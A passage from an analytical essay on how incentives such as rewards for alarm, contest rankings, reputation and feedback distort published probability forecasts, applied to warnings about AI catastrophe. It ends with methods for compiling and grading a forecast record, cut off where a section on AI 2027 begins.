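A reader who knows an issuer's incentives can tell whether its numbers may be too high or too low, but not by how much. A simple model gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. It starts with an issuer that cares only about accuracy, then adds a reward for sounding alarmed.

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, an issuer that cares only about accuracy does best by reporting what it believes. If its belief is *p* and its report is *r*, averaging over the two possible outcomes gives an expected penalty of

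$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The issuer can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The issuer controls only (*r* − *p*)², which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise.

### Adding a reward for alarm

Most issuers care about other things as well. Suppose an issuer would gain a side reward *b* by raising its stated risk from 0% to 100%, and a proportionate share of *b* for a smaller rise. The reward could be donations, press coverage or a law it wants. Let *w* be the weight it puts on accuracy, meaning what it would lose by being completely wrong. Leaving out the term it can't change, the issuer chooses *r* to maximise

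$$-w(r-p)^2 + br$$

The derivative is −2*w*(*r* − *p*) + *b*, and setting this to zero gives

$$r = p + \frac{b}{2w}$$

with a cap at 1 and a floor at 0. The table shows what an issuer who believes the risk is 5% would say.

| Side reward *b* | Weight on accuracy *w* | Shift *b*/(2*w*) | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | +10 points | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +40 points | 45% |
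| 0.2 | 0.1 | +100 points | 100% (cap) |
| −0.06 | 1 | −3 points | 2% |
| −0.2 | 1 | −10 points | 0% (floor) |

When *b* is 0.2 and *w* is 1, the largest possible reward for alarm is a fifth of the penalty for being completely wrong, yet the stated risk triples from 5% to 15%. This happens because a small exaggeration raises the reward much more than the expected penalty. Moving from 5% to 6% adds 0.002 to the reward and 0.0001 to the expected penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so the issuer stops at 15%, but no proper score can bring the stated risk back to 5% while the reward for alarm remains.

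A negative *b*, such as a developer's fear of losing customers, produces understatement. For small risks, the understatement is limited because nobody can state a probability below zero. If an issuer believes the risk is 5%, a reward of 0.2 for alarm raises the stated probability to 15%, while an equal reward for reassurance lowers it only to 0%. The understatement is half as large in percentage points, but the issuer has told readers that there is no danger.

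This calculation can describe people's behaviour even if they never do it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, note that forecasters may distort their numbers deliberately, may learn the distortion from flawed feedback, or may rise to the top because their sincere habits happen to suit the reward. A reward for alarm can therefore raise a whole field's published numbers even if nobody lies. Conscience works against this effect, because someone who hates to misstate a belief has a large *w* even if no one ever checks. For many people, this aversion may make up most of *w*.

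### Forecasts that nobody will score

The rest of *w* depends on how likely the forecast is to be scored. Suppose an issuer with no such scruples puts a weight of 1 on a forecast that is certain to be scored. If the chance of scoring is one in four, the weight falls to 0.25, and an issuer that believes 5% states 45%. If the chance is one in ten, it states 100% whatever it believes.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that honest reporting can remain an expert's best choice even if the report has only a small chance of being scored, because multiplying every possible score by the same constant doesn't change which report is best. That is correct when *b* is zero, and Lehmann assumes that the expert doesn't care what anyone does with the answer. But people who issue warnings almost always care, since they publish them to change what others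 do.

Long-range forecasts are especially poorly protected against a reward for alarm. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed past forecasting exercises and found that the incentives for accuracy were usually unclear or weak.

Forecasts of catastrophe have a further problem. Lehmann gives the example of an expert who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and receives payment only after the quarter ends. If the firm fails, there is no payment, so the expert does best by saying 0%. Similarly, nobody will collect the penalty for having put the risk of human extinction too low. If a future score is the only thing restraining the issuer, its expected penalty shrinks to *w*(1 − *p*)*r*², and its best statement becomes

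$$r = \frac{b}{2w(1-p)}$$

With no side reward, every issuer says 0%. With *b* = 0.2 and *w* = 1, an issuer who believes 1% says 10.1%, and one who believes 10% says 11.1%. A tenfold difference in belief shrinks to one percentage point, so the published number mostly reflects the reward. The honesty of extinction estimates, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, therefore depends very little on scoring and mostly on the forecaster's scruples and on colleagues who know what the forecaster thinks.

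### When readers allow for the bias

Below the cap, the model adds the same number of points to every belief, so a reader who knew *b* and *w* could calculate that number and subtract it. But an issuer who expects readers to do this will add more.

Economists call statements that nobody can verify and that carry no direct penalty for the speaker *cheap talk*. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys the theory, which goes back to a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. To illustrate the main result, suppose the true risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. An expert knows the figure. A regulator wants to act on it, but the expert wants the regulator to act as though the risk were ten points higher. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the expert would add ten points. If the regulator subtracted ten, the expert would add twenty, and so on,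 so the regulator can't rely on any exact figure the expert gives.

The expert can credibly send two vaguer messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". The regulator then acts on the middle of the stated range, which is 15% or 65%. If the risk is exactly 30%, the expert wants the regulator to act on 40%. This is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the expert has no reason to prefer either message. At any other risk the expert prefers the true message, so both messages are honest. If the expert wanted the regulator to add 25 points or more, even these two messages would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing. If the expert wanted to add less than about eight points, three ranges could be credible.

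Crawford and Sobel proved that this holds generally. When interests conflict, the expert can credibly communicate only a limited number of ranges, and communication improves as the interests come closer. It is also always possible that the reader ignores everything and the expert, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. A coarse rating may be all that a sceptical reader has reason to believe, so a company that rates a risk "low" instead of giving a percentage is not necessarily being evasive.

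According to Valsecchi, when two experts lean in opposite directions, a decision-maker always gains from consulting both, though the experts still don't reveal everything. A legislator should therefore learn more from a developer and a campaigner than from two campaigners. Valsecchi also says that repeated dealings help if the truth comes out after each one, because the expert then has a reputation for truthfulness to protect.

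### Reputation and contests

Some forecasters want nothing from the decision itself and only want people to think they are good at forecasting. That incentive doesn't quite reward accuracy. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed, in work that Valsecchi summarises, that if readers took every forecast as honest, such a forecaster would typically gain by misreporting. At best, the forecaster can convey which way their evidence points (for example, that the risk is higher than people think) but not how strongly.

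Concern for reputation can make forecasters copy each other. In a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, able experts all see the same evidence and weak ones see noise, so an expert who contradicts a respected colleague risks looking weak. An expert who copies the colleague and turns out to be wrong can share the blame. Concern for reputation can also push people away from the common view. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole found that, to appear able, newcomers exaggerate what they have just learned, because able people have better information and so move further from that view. Later the same people become reluctant to revise, since doing so would suggest that their earlier judgement was poor.

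None of this favours alarm or reassurance in itself. Herding keeps estimates close to whatever respected people said first, which might be a high figure among safety researchers and a low one inside a company. The theory suggests watching for newcomers with dramatic numbers and for established forecasters who stick to a published date for too long. An unchanged estimate is only a reason to look closer, because the evidence may not have changed either.

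Contests distort forecasts even when the organisers use a proper score. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler studied two forecasters who each wanted a good score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that people competing for rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple case in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and a rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, so she expects to win 80% of the time. This worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225, but the prize depends only on rank.

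People do this in practice. In 2017, the data-science site Kaggle hosted a contest to predict American college basketball results. The winner explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

The size of the effect depends on the number of questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when answering honestly. Distorting one answer raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With roughly ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helped much less.

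Adding more questions doesn't always restore honesty, however. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster far ahead of the field can gain by being too moderate, because this protects the lead. If the true chances are all 90% or 10% and the rivals say 50% throughout, the one person who knows the truth does better with 70% and 30% than with the true chances, even over 32 or more events. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest when each is unsure enough about the other.

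Public attention tends to go mostly to the forecaster who looks most accurate in hindsight. If a surprising disaster happens, someone who gave it a 95% chance is likely to become famous, while those who said 30% are not. This rewards flat dismissal too, because in every year without a disaster, a commentator who said 0% looks better than one who said 5%. A well-known forecaster already has attention to lose and may prefer to stay near the consensus.

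Scoring rules can reward alarm by accident. Sempere and Lawsen found this in 2021 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's penalty over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, and the question closes when the event happens or after a year. The early forecast counts for the whole score if the event happens, but the first two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by initially forecasting 74%. Questions on whether an AI accident will happen before some date often have this form. Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the flaw and that the in-house site for its best forecasters used a proper scoring rule.

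### Rain and company earnings

Weather forecasting provides unusually clear evidence of a reward for alarm, because anyone can check within a day whether rain fell. In 2002 Eric Floehr began collecting American forecasts and comparing them with the weather. Rain fell as often as the government's National Weather Service predicted. When the commercial Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Some local television stations were worse, and when they gave a 100% chance, it rained 70% of the time.

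According to the statistician Nate Silver, the Weather Channel openly admitted to inflating low probabilities of rain, a practice forecasters call *wet bias*. Viewers tend to treat a small chance of rain as no chance and get angry when it rains, but few complain about unexpected sunshine.

Floehr's comparison isn't an experiment, because nobody assigned forecasters to employers at random, but the admission makes it hard to blame the gap on poor meteorology. The model above is too simple. It adds the same amount to every belief, but the Weather Channel added 15 points to a 5% chance and nothing to a 70% chance. The channel's reward for alarm was apparently concentrated at the low end, where viewers who got rained on would feel misled. Most catastrophe forecasts are also in that range. Anyone with a few months of records could work out that the channel's 20% meant 5%, but there are no comparable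 records for estimates of AI catastrophe.

Financial analysts have tended to be too optimistic. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2018) compared forecasts of annual earnings per share with the results for 2,812 American, European, British and Japanese companies between 1987 and 2004. The average forecast was about 60% too high a year before the results and still about 10% too high one month before. Assuming that next year's earnings would equal last year's produced similar errors a year ahead, with less bias.

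Guedj and Bouchaud mention several possible causes of analysts' optimism: their employers profit from rising markets, good news is easier to publish, and companies may supply rosy information. The bias shrinks as the date for checking a forecast approaches. That fits the idea that people exaggerate less when they will soon be checked, but analysts also know more by then, so the pattern doesn't establish a motive.

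The analysts agreed with each other five to ten times more closely than with the actual results. Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that they were copying one another, because honest people working from ambiguous information should disagree about as much as they err. Close agreement doesn't prove copying, however, because all the analysts of one company read the same accounts, and if its main factory burns down they will all be wrong in the same direction. The agreement is still a good reason not to treat their forecasts as independent evidence, even though each American company had roughly eleven analysts on average. The same applies to AI researchers who read the same papers and give similar probabilities of disaster. The analysts' errors tended to be larger where their forecasts were further apart (a correlation of 0.46), so disagreement did carry some information.

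### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to cancel the side reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) introduced scoring rules that give experts an incentive to forecast truthfully even when they have a stake in the decision. In the model above, this would mean charging *b* for each unit of stated risk. But setting the charge requires knowing *b*, and nobody knows how much a non-profit gains from a frightening forecast or a developer from a reassuring one.

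Contests are easier to fix. Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, no contest can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 50% plus half of her score minus her rival's, where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

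In those figures, however, her better forecast gives her barely more than an even chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues propose running one lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version keeps people honest only if learning about one event would not change their beliefs about the others. AI forecasts often don't meet that condition, because a sudden jump in capability would change the odds of many events at once.

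A fair lottery also does not remove rewards from outside the contest. Sempere and Lawsen warn that the prestige of a high rank may be worth more than the prize, and that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise. Organisers could keep the winners' names secret, but they might then have to offer more money. Secrecy would also be odd for AI warnings, because the public needs to know whose warnings have proved accurate.

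Scoring forecasters as a group gives them a reason to share what they know, which competition discourages. One leading forecaster on the site Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that withholding information was an advantage. But a group score gives members who do no work the same reward as those who do.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes *reciprocal scoring*, which uses other people's judgement in place of the missing outcome when a question won't resolve for decades. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can learn within days how well they did, even on a question about the next 25 years. If each team expects the other to think carefully and report honestly,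 its own best guess at the truth is also its best guess at the other team's answer.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. The study gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online, randomly assigned to three groups: reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score based on real outcomes, and no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. Lehmann notes that the trial differed from the proposal, in which two similar groups predict each other. Participants under reciprocal scoring instead predicted the answers of a separate team of proven "superforecasters", whom they may have trusted more than themselves.

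Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a bias that both teams share. If everyone knows that people in the field usually say 10%, both teams can say 10% and score perfectly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that such scores are imperfect proxies and that organisers must prevent collusion and lazy guessing.

The work continues at the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. Its *About FRI* page lists methods to "incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among its projects. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, including reciprocal scoring, for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer, and could not yet recommend any for use in policy or business. The evidence was sparse and weak, mainly because most mechanisms are so complicated that participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

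## Early alarms and warnings that prevent what they warn of

An issuer that gains nothing from alarm and always publishes what it believes can still issue many false alarms. This happens when the burden of a precaution is so light compared with the harm that even a small probability of harm justifies a warning. It also happens when people act on a warning and prevent the harm. Showing that an issuer exaggerates requires ruling out both explanations.

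### Warning at a low probability

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens, and doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, which gives the *cost-loss rule*:

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a precaution costs *C* = 1 and prevents a loss of *L* = 100, the threshold for warning is a 1% risk. An honest issuer who sees a 2% risk should therefore warn, even though about 98 of every 100 such warnings will be false alarms. In those 100 cases, the precautions would cost 100 in total, while doing nothing would lead to losses of about 200. If the precaution only lowers the probability of the loss from *p* to *p′*, it is worth taking when (*p* − *p′*)*L* is greater than *C*, so a less effective precaution is justified only at a higher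 risk.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable. They supposed that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and the sheep are worth $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his alarms might then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

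The 90% figure applies if every alarm comes right at the threshold. If all probabilities from 0% to 100% were equally common, only 45% of an honest boy's alarms would be false, because many would come when a wolf was likely. Two honest issuers with the same threshold can therefore have very different false-alarm rates if one deals with rarer dangers.

The rule becomes hard to apply to human extinction. The threshold falls as *L* rises, so someone who considers the loss unlimited would warn at any probability above zero, and their warnings would not indicate how likely extinction is. *C* can also be large, since a long pause in AI development, for example, might delay new medicines. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about whether to warn, and a critic of the warning may be objecting to the values given to *C* and *L* rather than to the probability.

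### Separating skill from the threshold

In *signal detection theory*, how well someone can tell dangerous cases from safe ones is separate from how much evidence they need before they warn. Imagine that an evaluator gives each AI model a danger score. Safe models average 0, dangerous ones average a higher number, *d′*, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *d′* measures the evaluator's skill, because the groups' scores overlap less as it rises. The alarm threshold is the score at which the evaluator warns.

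The table compares invented evaluators who each examine 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Evaluator | Skill (*d′*) | Warns at a score of | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Warnings that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, low threshold | 2 | 1 | 17 of 20 | 155 of 980 | 90% |
| Skilled, high threshold | 2 | 2 | 10 of 20 | 22 of 980 | 69% |
| Unskilled, high threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 of 20 | 22 of 980 | 88% |

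The skilled evaluator with the low threshold has the highest share of false alarms but misses the fewest dangerous models. Someone who judged only by false alarms would rank that evaluator below the unskilled one, who misses 17 of the 20.

To recover skill from a record, take the share of dangerous cases that drew a warning (*H*) and the share of safe cases that did (*F*), and calculate

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

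where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The skilled evaluator with the low threshold caught 84% of dangerous models and flagged 16% of safe ones, so *d′* is 1 − (−1) = 2. Raising the threshold changes both shares but leaves *d′* at 2. The calculation requires a count of the safe cases that drew no warning and of the dangers that nobody warned about. Critics of AI warnings rarely have either, because a list of failed warnings includes neither.

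American tornado warnings do have such a record. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that the largest changes came in 2012, when the service shortened its default warning period and apparently tried harder to reduce false alarms. The share of false alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes detected and the average notice people received. Anyone who looked only at false alarms would have thought the warnings had improved. According to Glahn's (2005) summary of an earlier analysis by Brooks, forecasters seemed to have changed their threshold in the opposite direction between the early and late 1990s, detecting more tornadoes in return for a small increase in false alarms.

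### Whether people stop responding

The cost-loss rule assumes that people keep responding to warnings. If false alarms make them stop, each one does further harm, and an issuer may do better with a higher threshold.

Roulston and Smith calculated how much higher a warning threshold should be when false alarms make people less likely to obey. Their simplest version assumes that the chance of people obeying a warning equals the issuer's threshold, so an issuer who warns at 10% is obeyed 10% of the time. It also assumes that all probabilities are equally common and that precautions cost almost nothing. A higher threshold makes people more obedient but leaves more dangers without a warning. The best compromise is about 58%, although the ordinary rule would put the threshold near zero. The British Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time. Catastrophe warnings probably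 resemble another case they tested, in which high probabilities are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms. In that case, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings, which the issuer could seldom give.

Real-world evidence on false-alarm fatigue is mixed. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report that about 74% of American tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. They note that much of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found that false alarms did not make people respond less to warnings. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas of the United States with different shares of false alarms, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12%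 to 29% more expected deaths. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning.

Trainor and colleagues instead surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had actually done. The share of false alarms in a person's county predicted whether they had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. In the south-eastern United States, by contrast, the actual share did not predict protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

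An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. For half the students, protection cost 75 tokens, and since the chance of a loss averaged 50%, their best policy without a forecast was to take the risk. When a forecast implied that these students should pay, 62% of decisions followed a bare recommendation, 88% followed a stated probability, and 82% followed the two together. Earlier false alarms made students less likely to depart from their usual choice, especially when they received bare recommendations. A follow-up found little sign that explaining how the advice was calculated could replace stating the probability.

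The losses in the game were small and frequent, so the students quickly learned whether the forecasts were reliable. Someone warned of a 1% chance of catastrophe can't learn that way. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022), the villagers hear an honest probability and still treat each night without a wolf as proof that the boy is an alarmist. Three such nights in a row are 86% likely if he is right and 97% likely if the true chance is only 1%, so they are very weak evidence against him. If his 5% estimate is correct, the chance of seeing no wolf falls below 5% only after 59 alarms.

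Explaining a false alarm afterwards seems to help. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond as readily to the next one, but that warnings about hazards with a high share of false alarms have become less effective over time at prompting early action. An issuer that warns even when the probability is low therefore has good reason to say so beforehand and to report later what happened.

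### Warnings that change the outcome

A rain forecast has no effect on the rain, but a warning about AI may change what companies and legislators do. Suppose an issuer believes that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening if nobody acts. The warning brings action 60% of the time, and action cuts the risk to 5%. The share of warnings that a disaster follows is then

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 11\%$$

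After 100 such warnings, a critic would expect 20 disasters from the issuer's figure but count about 11. The signed error would average +9 percentage points, and the issuer would appear to have overstated the risk by nearly a factor of two, even though every forecast was honest.

Separating the warnings that people acted on from those they ignored can reveal the mistake. We expect 3 disasters among the 60 warnings that people acted on and 8 (20%) among the 40 they ignored. But this check works only if the ignored cases were otherwise as dangerous as the others. If officials use their own information to act on the worst cases, the ignored cases will be safer than average, and the issuer will again look too alarmed.

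The 20% is a *conditional forecast*, a probability that assumes a specified course of action, but the critic has scored it as an unconditional one. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that the same confusion explains part of the disagreement about AI. Some people may quietly assume that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, while others assume that neither will happen. The essay also observes that climate scientists often sound more dire in the popular media than in their papers, and suggests they fear that a forecast allowing for society's response would weaken that response. Such a scientist could be honest about the conditional risk and still mislead readers who take it as an unconditional prediction.

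The essay also argues that some self-defeating predictions can't be accurate. A commenter replied that an accurate prediction exists if the response changes smoothly with the stated risk. Suppose the chance of action is three times the stated risk, so a forecast of 20% leads to action 60% of the time, as before. A forecast of 13.8% then leads to action 41% of the time, and the disaster happens 13.8% of the time. If officials instead always act on forecasts of 15% or higher and never on lower ones, no forecast is accurate, because the risk stays at 20% after any forecast below 15% and falls to 5% after any other.

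Even when an accurate number exists, publishing it can do harm. In this example, the accurate forecast of 13.8% leads to more disasters than a forecast of 20%, because fewer people act on it. The Brier score, where lower is better, also slightly favours exaggeration here, even without any outside reward for alarm. The expected score is 0.119 for a forecast of 13.8% and 0.106 for 20%, and it is lowest at about 22%. A higher forecast leads more people to act, which makes the disaster rarer and so easier to predict. The Brier score is no longer a proper scoring rule when the forecast affects the event.

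### What feedback does to a test for bias

However, the direction of the distortion depends on the situation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) studies a forecaster who predicts a quantity such as inflation and wants only to minimise the squared error. The forecaster knows what the quantity would be without any action. A policymaker infers this value from the forecast and tries to move the outcome towards a known target. The forecaster doesn't know how strongly the policymaker will respond on this occasion.

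Suppose inflation would reach 6% without action and the target is 2%. The policymaker is equally likely to close a tenth or nine-tenths of the gap. On average half the gap closes, so the forecaster expects inflation of 4%. But the forecast that minimises the squared error in this model is 3.2%. A higher forecast would provoke a larger response, which would make inflation harder to predict because the strength of the response is uncertain. The forecaster therefore accepts some bias to make the outcome more predictable.

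If *θ* is the outcome without action, *y*ᵀ the target and *τ*² the variance in the strength of the response, the average gap between outcome and forecast is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\tau^2}}{2}\,(\theta - y^T)$$

In the example *τ*² is 0.16, so the forecast falls short by a fifth of the four-point distance to the target, or 0.8 points. If the forecaster knew exactly how the policymaker would respond, *τ*² would be zero and the bias would disappear. It would also disappear if the policymaker ignored the forecast, so the bias requires both influence over the policymaker and uncertainty about the response.

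In the model, the forecast always moves towards the target. If policymakers want to reduce a danger, the forecast therefore understates the expected outcome. An issuer whose forecasts are too high cannot use this model to defend them. It would have to show that the forecasts were conditional, or that it was predicting a yes-or-no event like the one above, where the incentive can be to overstate the risk.

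The model also undermines a standard test for bias, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, which fits a straight line to outcomes plotted against forecasts. Good forecasts should give a line through zero with a slope of one when there is no feedback, but feedback can make the slope zero or even negative when the forecasts are as good as possible. If the policymaker closes the whole gap on average, outcomes stay around the target whatever the forecast was, so the slope is zero and the forecasts appear to have no skill, even though the policymaker relied on them completely.

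Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu found patterns like these in the inflation forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers. Averaged over ten-year periods, the forecasts were biased for long stretches, but the direction changed over time. The slope was close to one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, turned negative by the mid-2000s, and later could not be distinguished from zero. Other economists have attributed such results to forecasters' irrationality, or to their belief that errors in one direction do more damage. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer feedback as a third explanation, without claiming it is the only one. So if people acted on the forecasts, a failed test can't show by itself that the forecaster had a motive to mislead.

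### Testing the claim that the warning worked

Any issuer whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster, and the absence of a disaster is little evidence either way. In the earlier example, an honest 20% warning is followed by no disaster 89% of the time. If the issuer had exaggerated a true risk of 2%, and action cut that risk by the same three-quarters, there would be no disaster 99% of the time. Three further kinds of evidence help distinguish honest warnings from exaggerated ones.

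The best evidence that a warning prevented harm is a conditional forecast that the issuer published beforehand, with separate probabilities for action and inaction. An issuer who first mentions the condition after the deadline could be making excuses for a bad forecast. The issuer should also say who did what because of the warning, and how that prevented the harm. If nobody changed anything, the warning can't have worked. There should also be comparable cases in which no one acted, because if those turned out just as well, the precaution probably achieved little.

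People on both sides of this argument cite the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. After years of warnings, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates. The date passed with few serious failures, and people began to dispute whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or the experts had imagined one.

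The Year 2000 bug was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch an unrepaired program fail, which is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without action. Some faults also went unrepaired. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

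Comparisons between countries favour the sceptics. Italy and South Korea spent far less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain and did not suffer noticeably more faults. Defenders of the spending reply that such countries relied less on old, specially written software and received corrected versions of common programs from abroad. If so, these countries do not show what happens when no one acts. The evidence supports the claim that repairs prevented many faults, but it gives much less support to the predictions that banks and power grids would collapse. If those predictions had been right, the countries that prepared least should have come closer to disaster.

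There are few comparisons of this kind in AI. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so no one could see what the model would have done in public use. A forecast of harm "if OpenAI releases it in October" should count as neither a false alarm nor a success, because its condition was never met.

### What an issuer should publish

Roulston and Smith recommend that weather forecasters publish only probabilities and leave decisions to the people who bear the costs. A forecaster who says "evacuate" has assumed what evacuation costs the people warned and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Organisations that issue warnings to make others guard against a harm find this advice harder to follow, but they can still **publish the probability, the alarm threshold and the assumed response separately**. A developer can do the same when it gives a model a high risk level as a precaution,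 before it is sure that the danger exists.

In a hypothetical warning of this form, the issuer might estimate a 20% chance that an AI agent causes a regional power cut by 31 December 2027 if grid operators add no safeguards, a 5% chance if they install a specified set, and a 60% chance that they install them. The issuer would also state that it warns when the risk without safeguards is 2% or higher, because the safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk and cost 1.5% of the damage from a power cut.

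Readers can then dispute each part separately. Someone who thinks the safeguards would cost ten times as much should want a threshold of 20%, but has no reason to change the probabilities. After the deadline, anyone can check whether the operators installed the safeguards and score the forecast for that case. Bolton and Katok's results suggest that adding a probability to a recommendation would make people more willing to act on an unusual warning.

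An issuer could still abuse conditional forecasts by attaching its most frightening figure to a condition it expects never to be met. This is easier to notice if the issuer also publishes how likely it thinks each response is. If it gives a 90% risk for a course of action it considers 1% likely, the 90% figure will almost never be tested, and readers should pay more attention to the forecast for what the issuer expects people to do.

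## Assembling a forecast record that can be scored

Few issuers publish their probabilities, thresholds and assumptions separately, so anyone who wants to score them usually has to compile a record from essays, interviews and posts. The compiler decides which forecasts to include and what each one meant. Someone who already knows which forecasts came true can tilt the record without intending to, so the compiler should make these decisions as early as possible and in this order:

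1. Fix the issuer, the period and the sources in writing before reading any forecasts. One choice might be everything the AI Futures Project published in 2025, plus every podcast its staff appeared on.
2. Collect every forecast within those limits, including dull and reassuring ones.
3. Copy the exact words, the date and any probability or condition, and archive the page the same day.
4. Write a resolution rule that gives the event, the threshold, the deadline and the source that will settle the matter. If the deadline has passed, someone who doesn't know the outcome should write the rule.
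5. Remove the issuer's name, have two people grade each forecast separately, and publish how often they disagreed.
6. Keep the forecasts that nobody can resolve, and report how many there are and why.

Collecting only famous forecasts can make forecasters look worse or better than they are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 five of its twelve forecasts had settled, and only one had come true. That is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because loud predictions tend to be extreme. Famous successes mislead in the other direction. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, published a forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander, later his co-author, wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed exceptions, such as AI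 beating humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than forecast. The 2021 post may well show skill, but we can't tell how much without knowing how many similar forecasts from that year failed.

Removing the issuer's name won't disguise a well-known forecast. For such a forecast, one person can establish the facts, such as the best score on a test by a certain date, without seeing the forecast. A second person can then compare the forecast with the facts.

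The unresolved forecasts matter because an issuer can look accurate by being vague. If an issuer makes 40 forecasts, but only 10 can be resolved and 8 of those come true, "80% right" describes only a quarter of the record.

### Handling vague wording

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress from 2025 until it far exceeds human abilities. It provides good examples because its authors wanted people to check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later compared the first part of the scenario with events.

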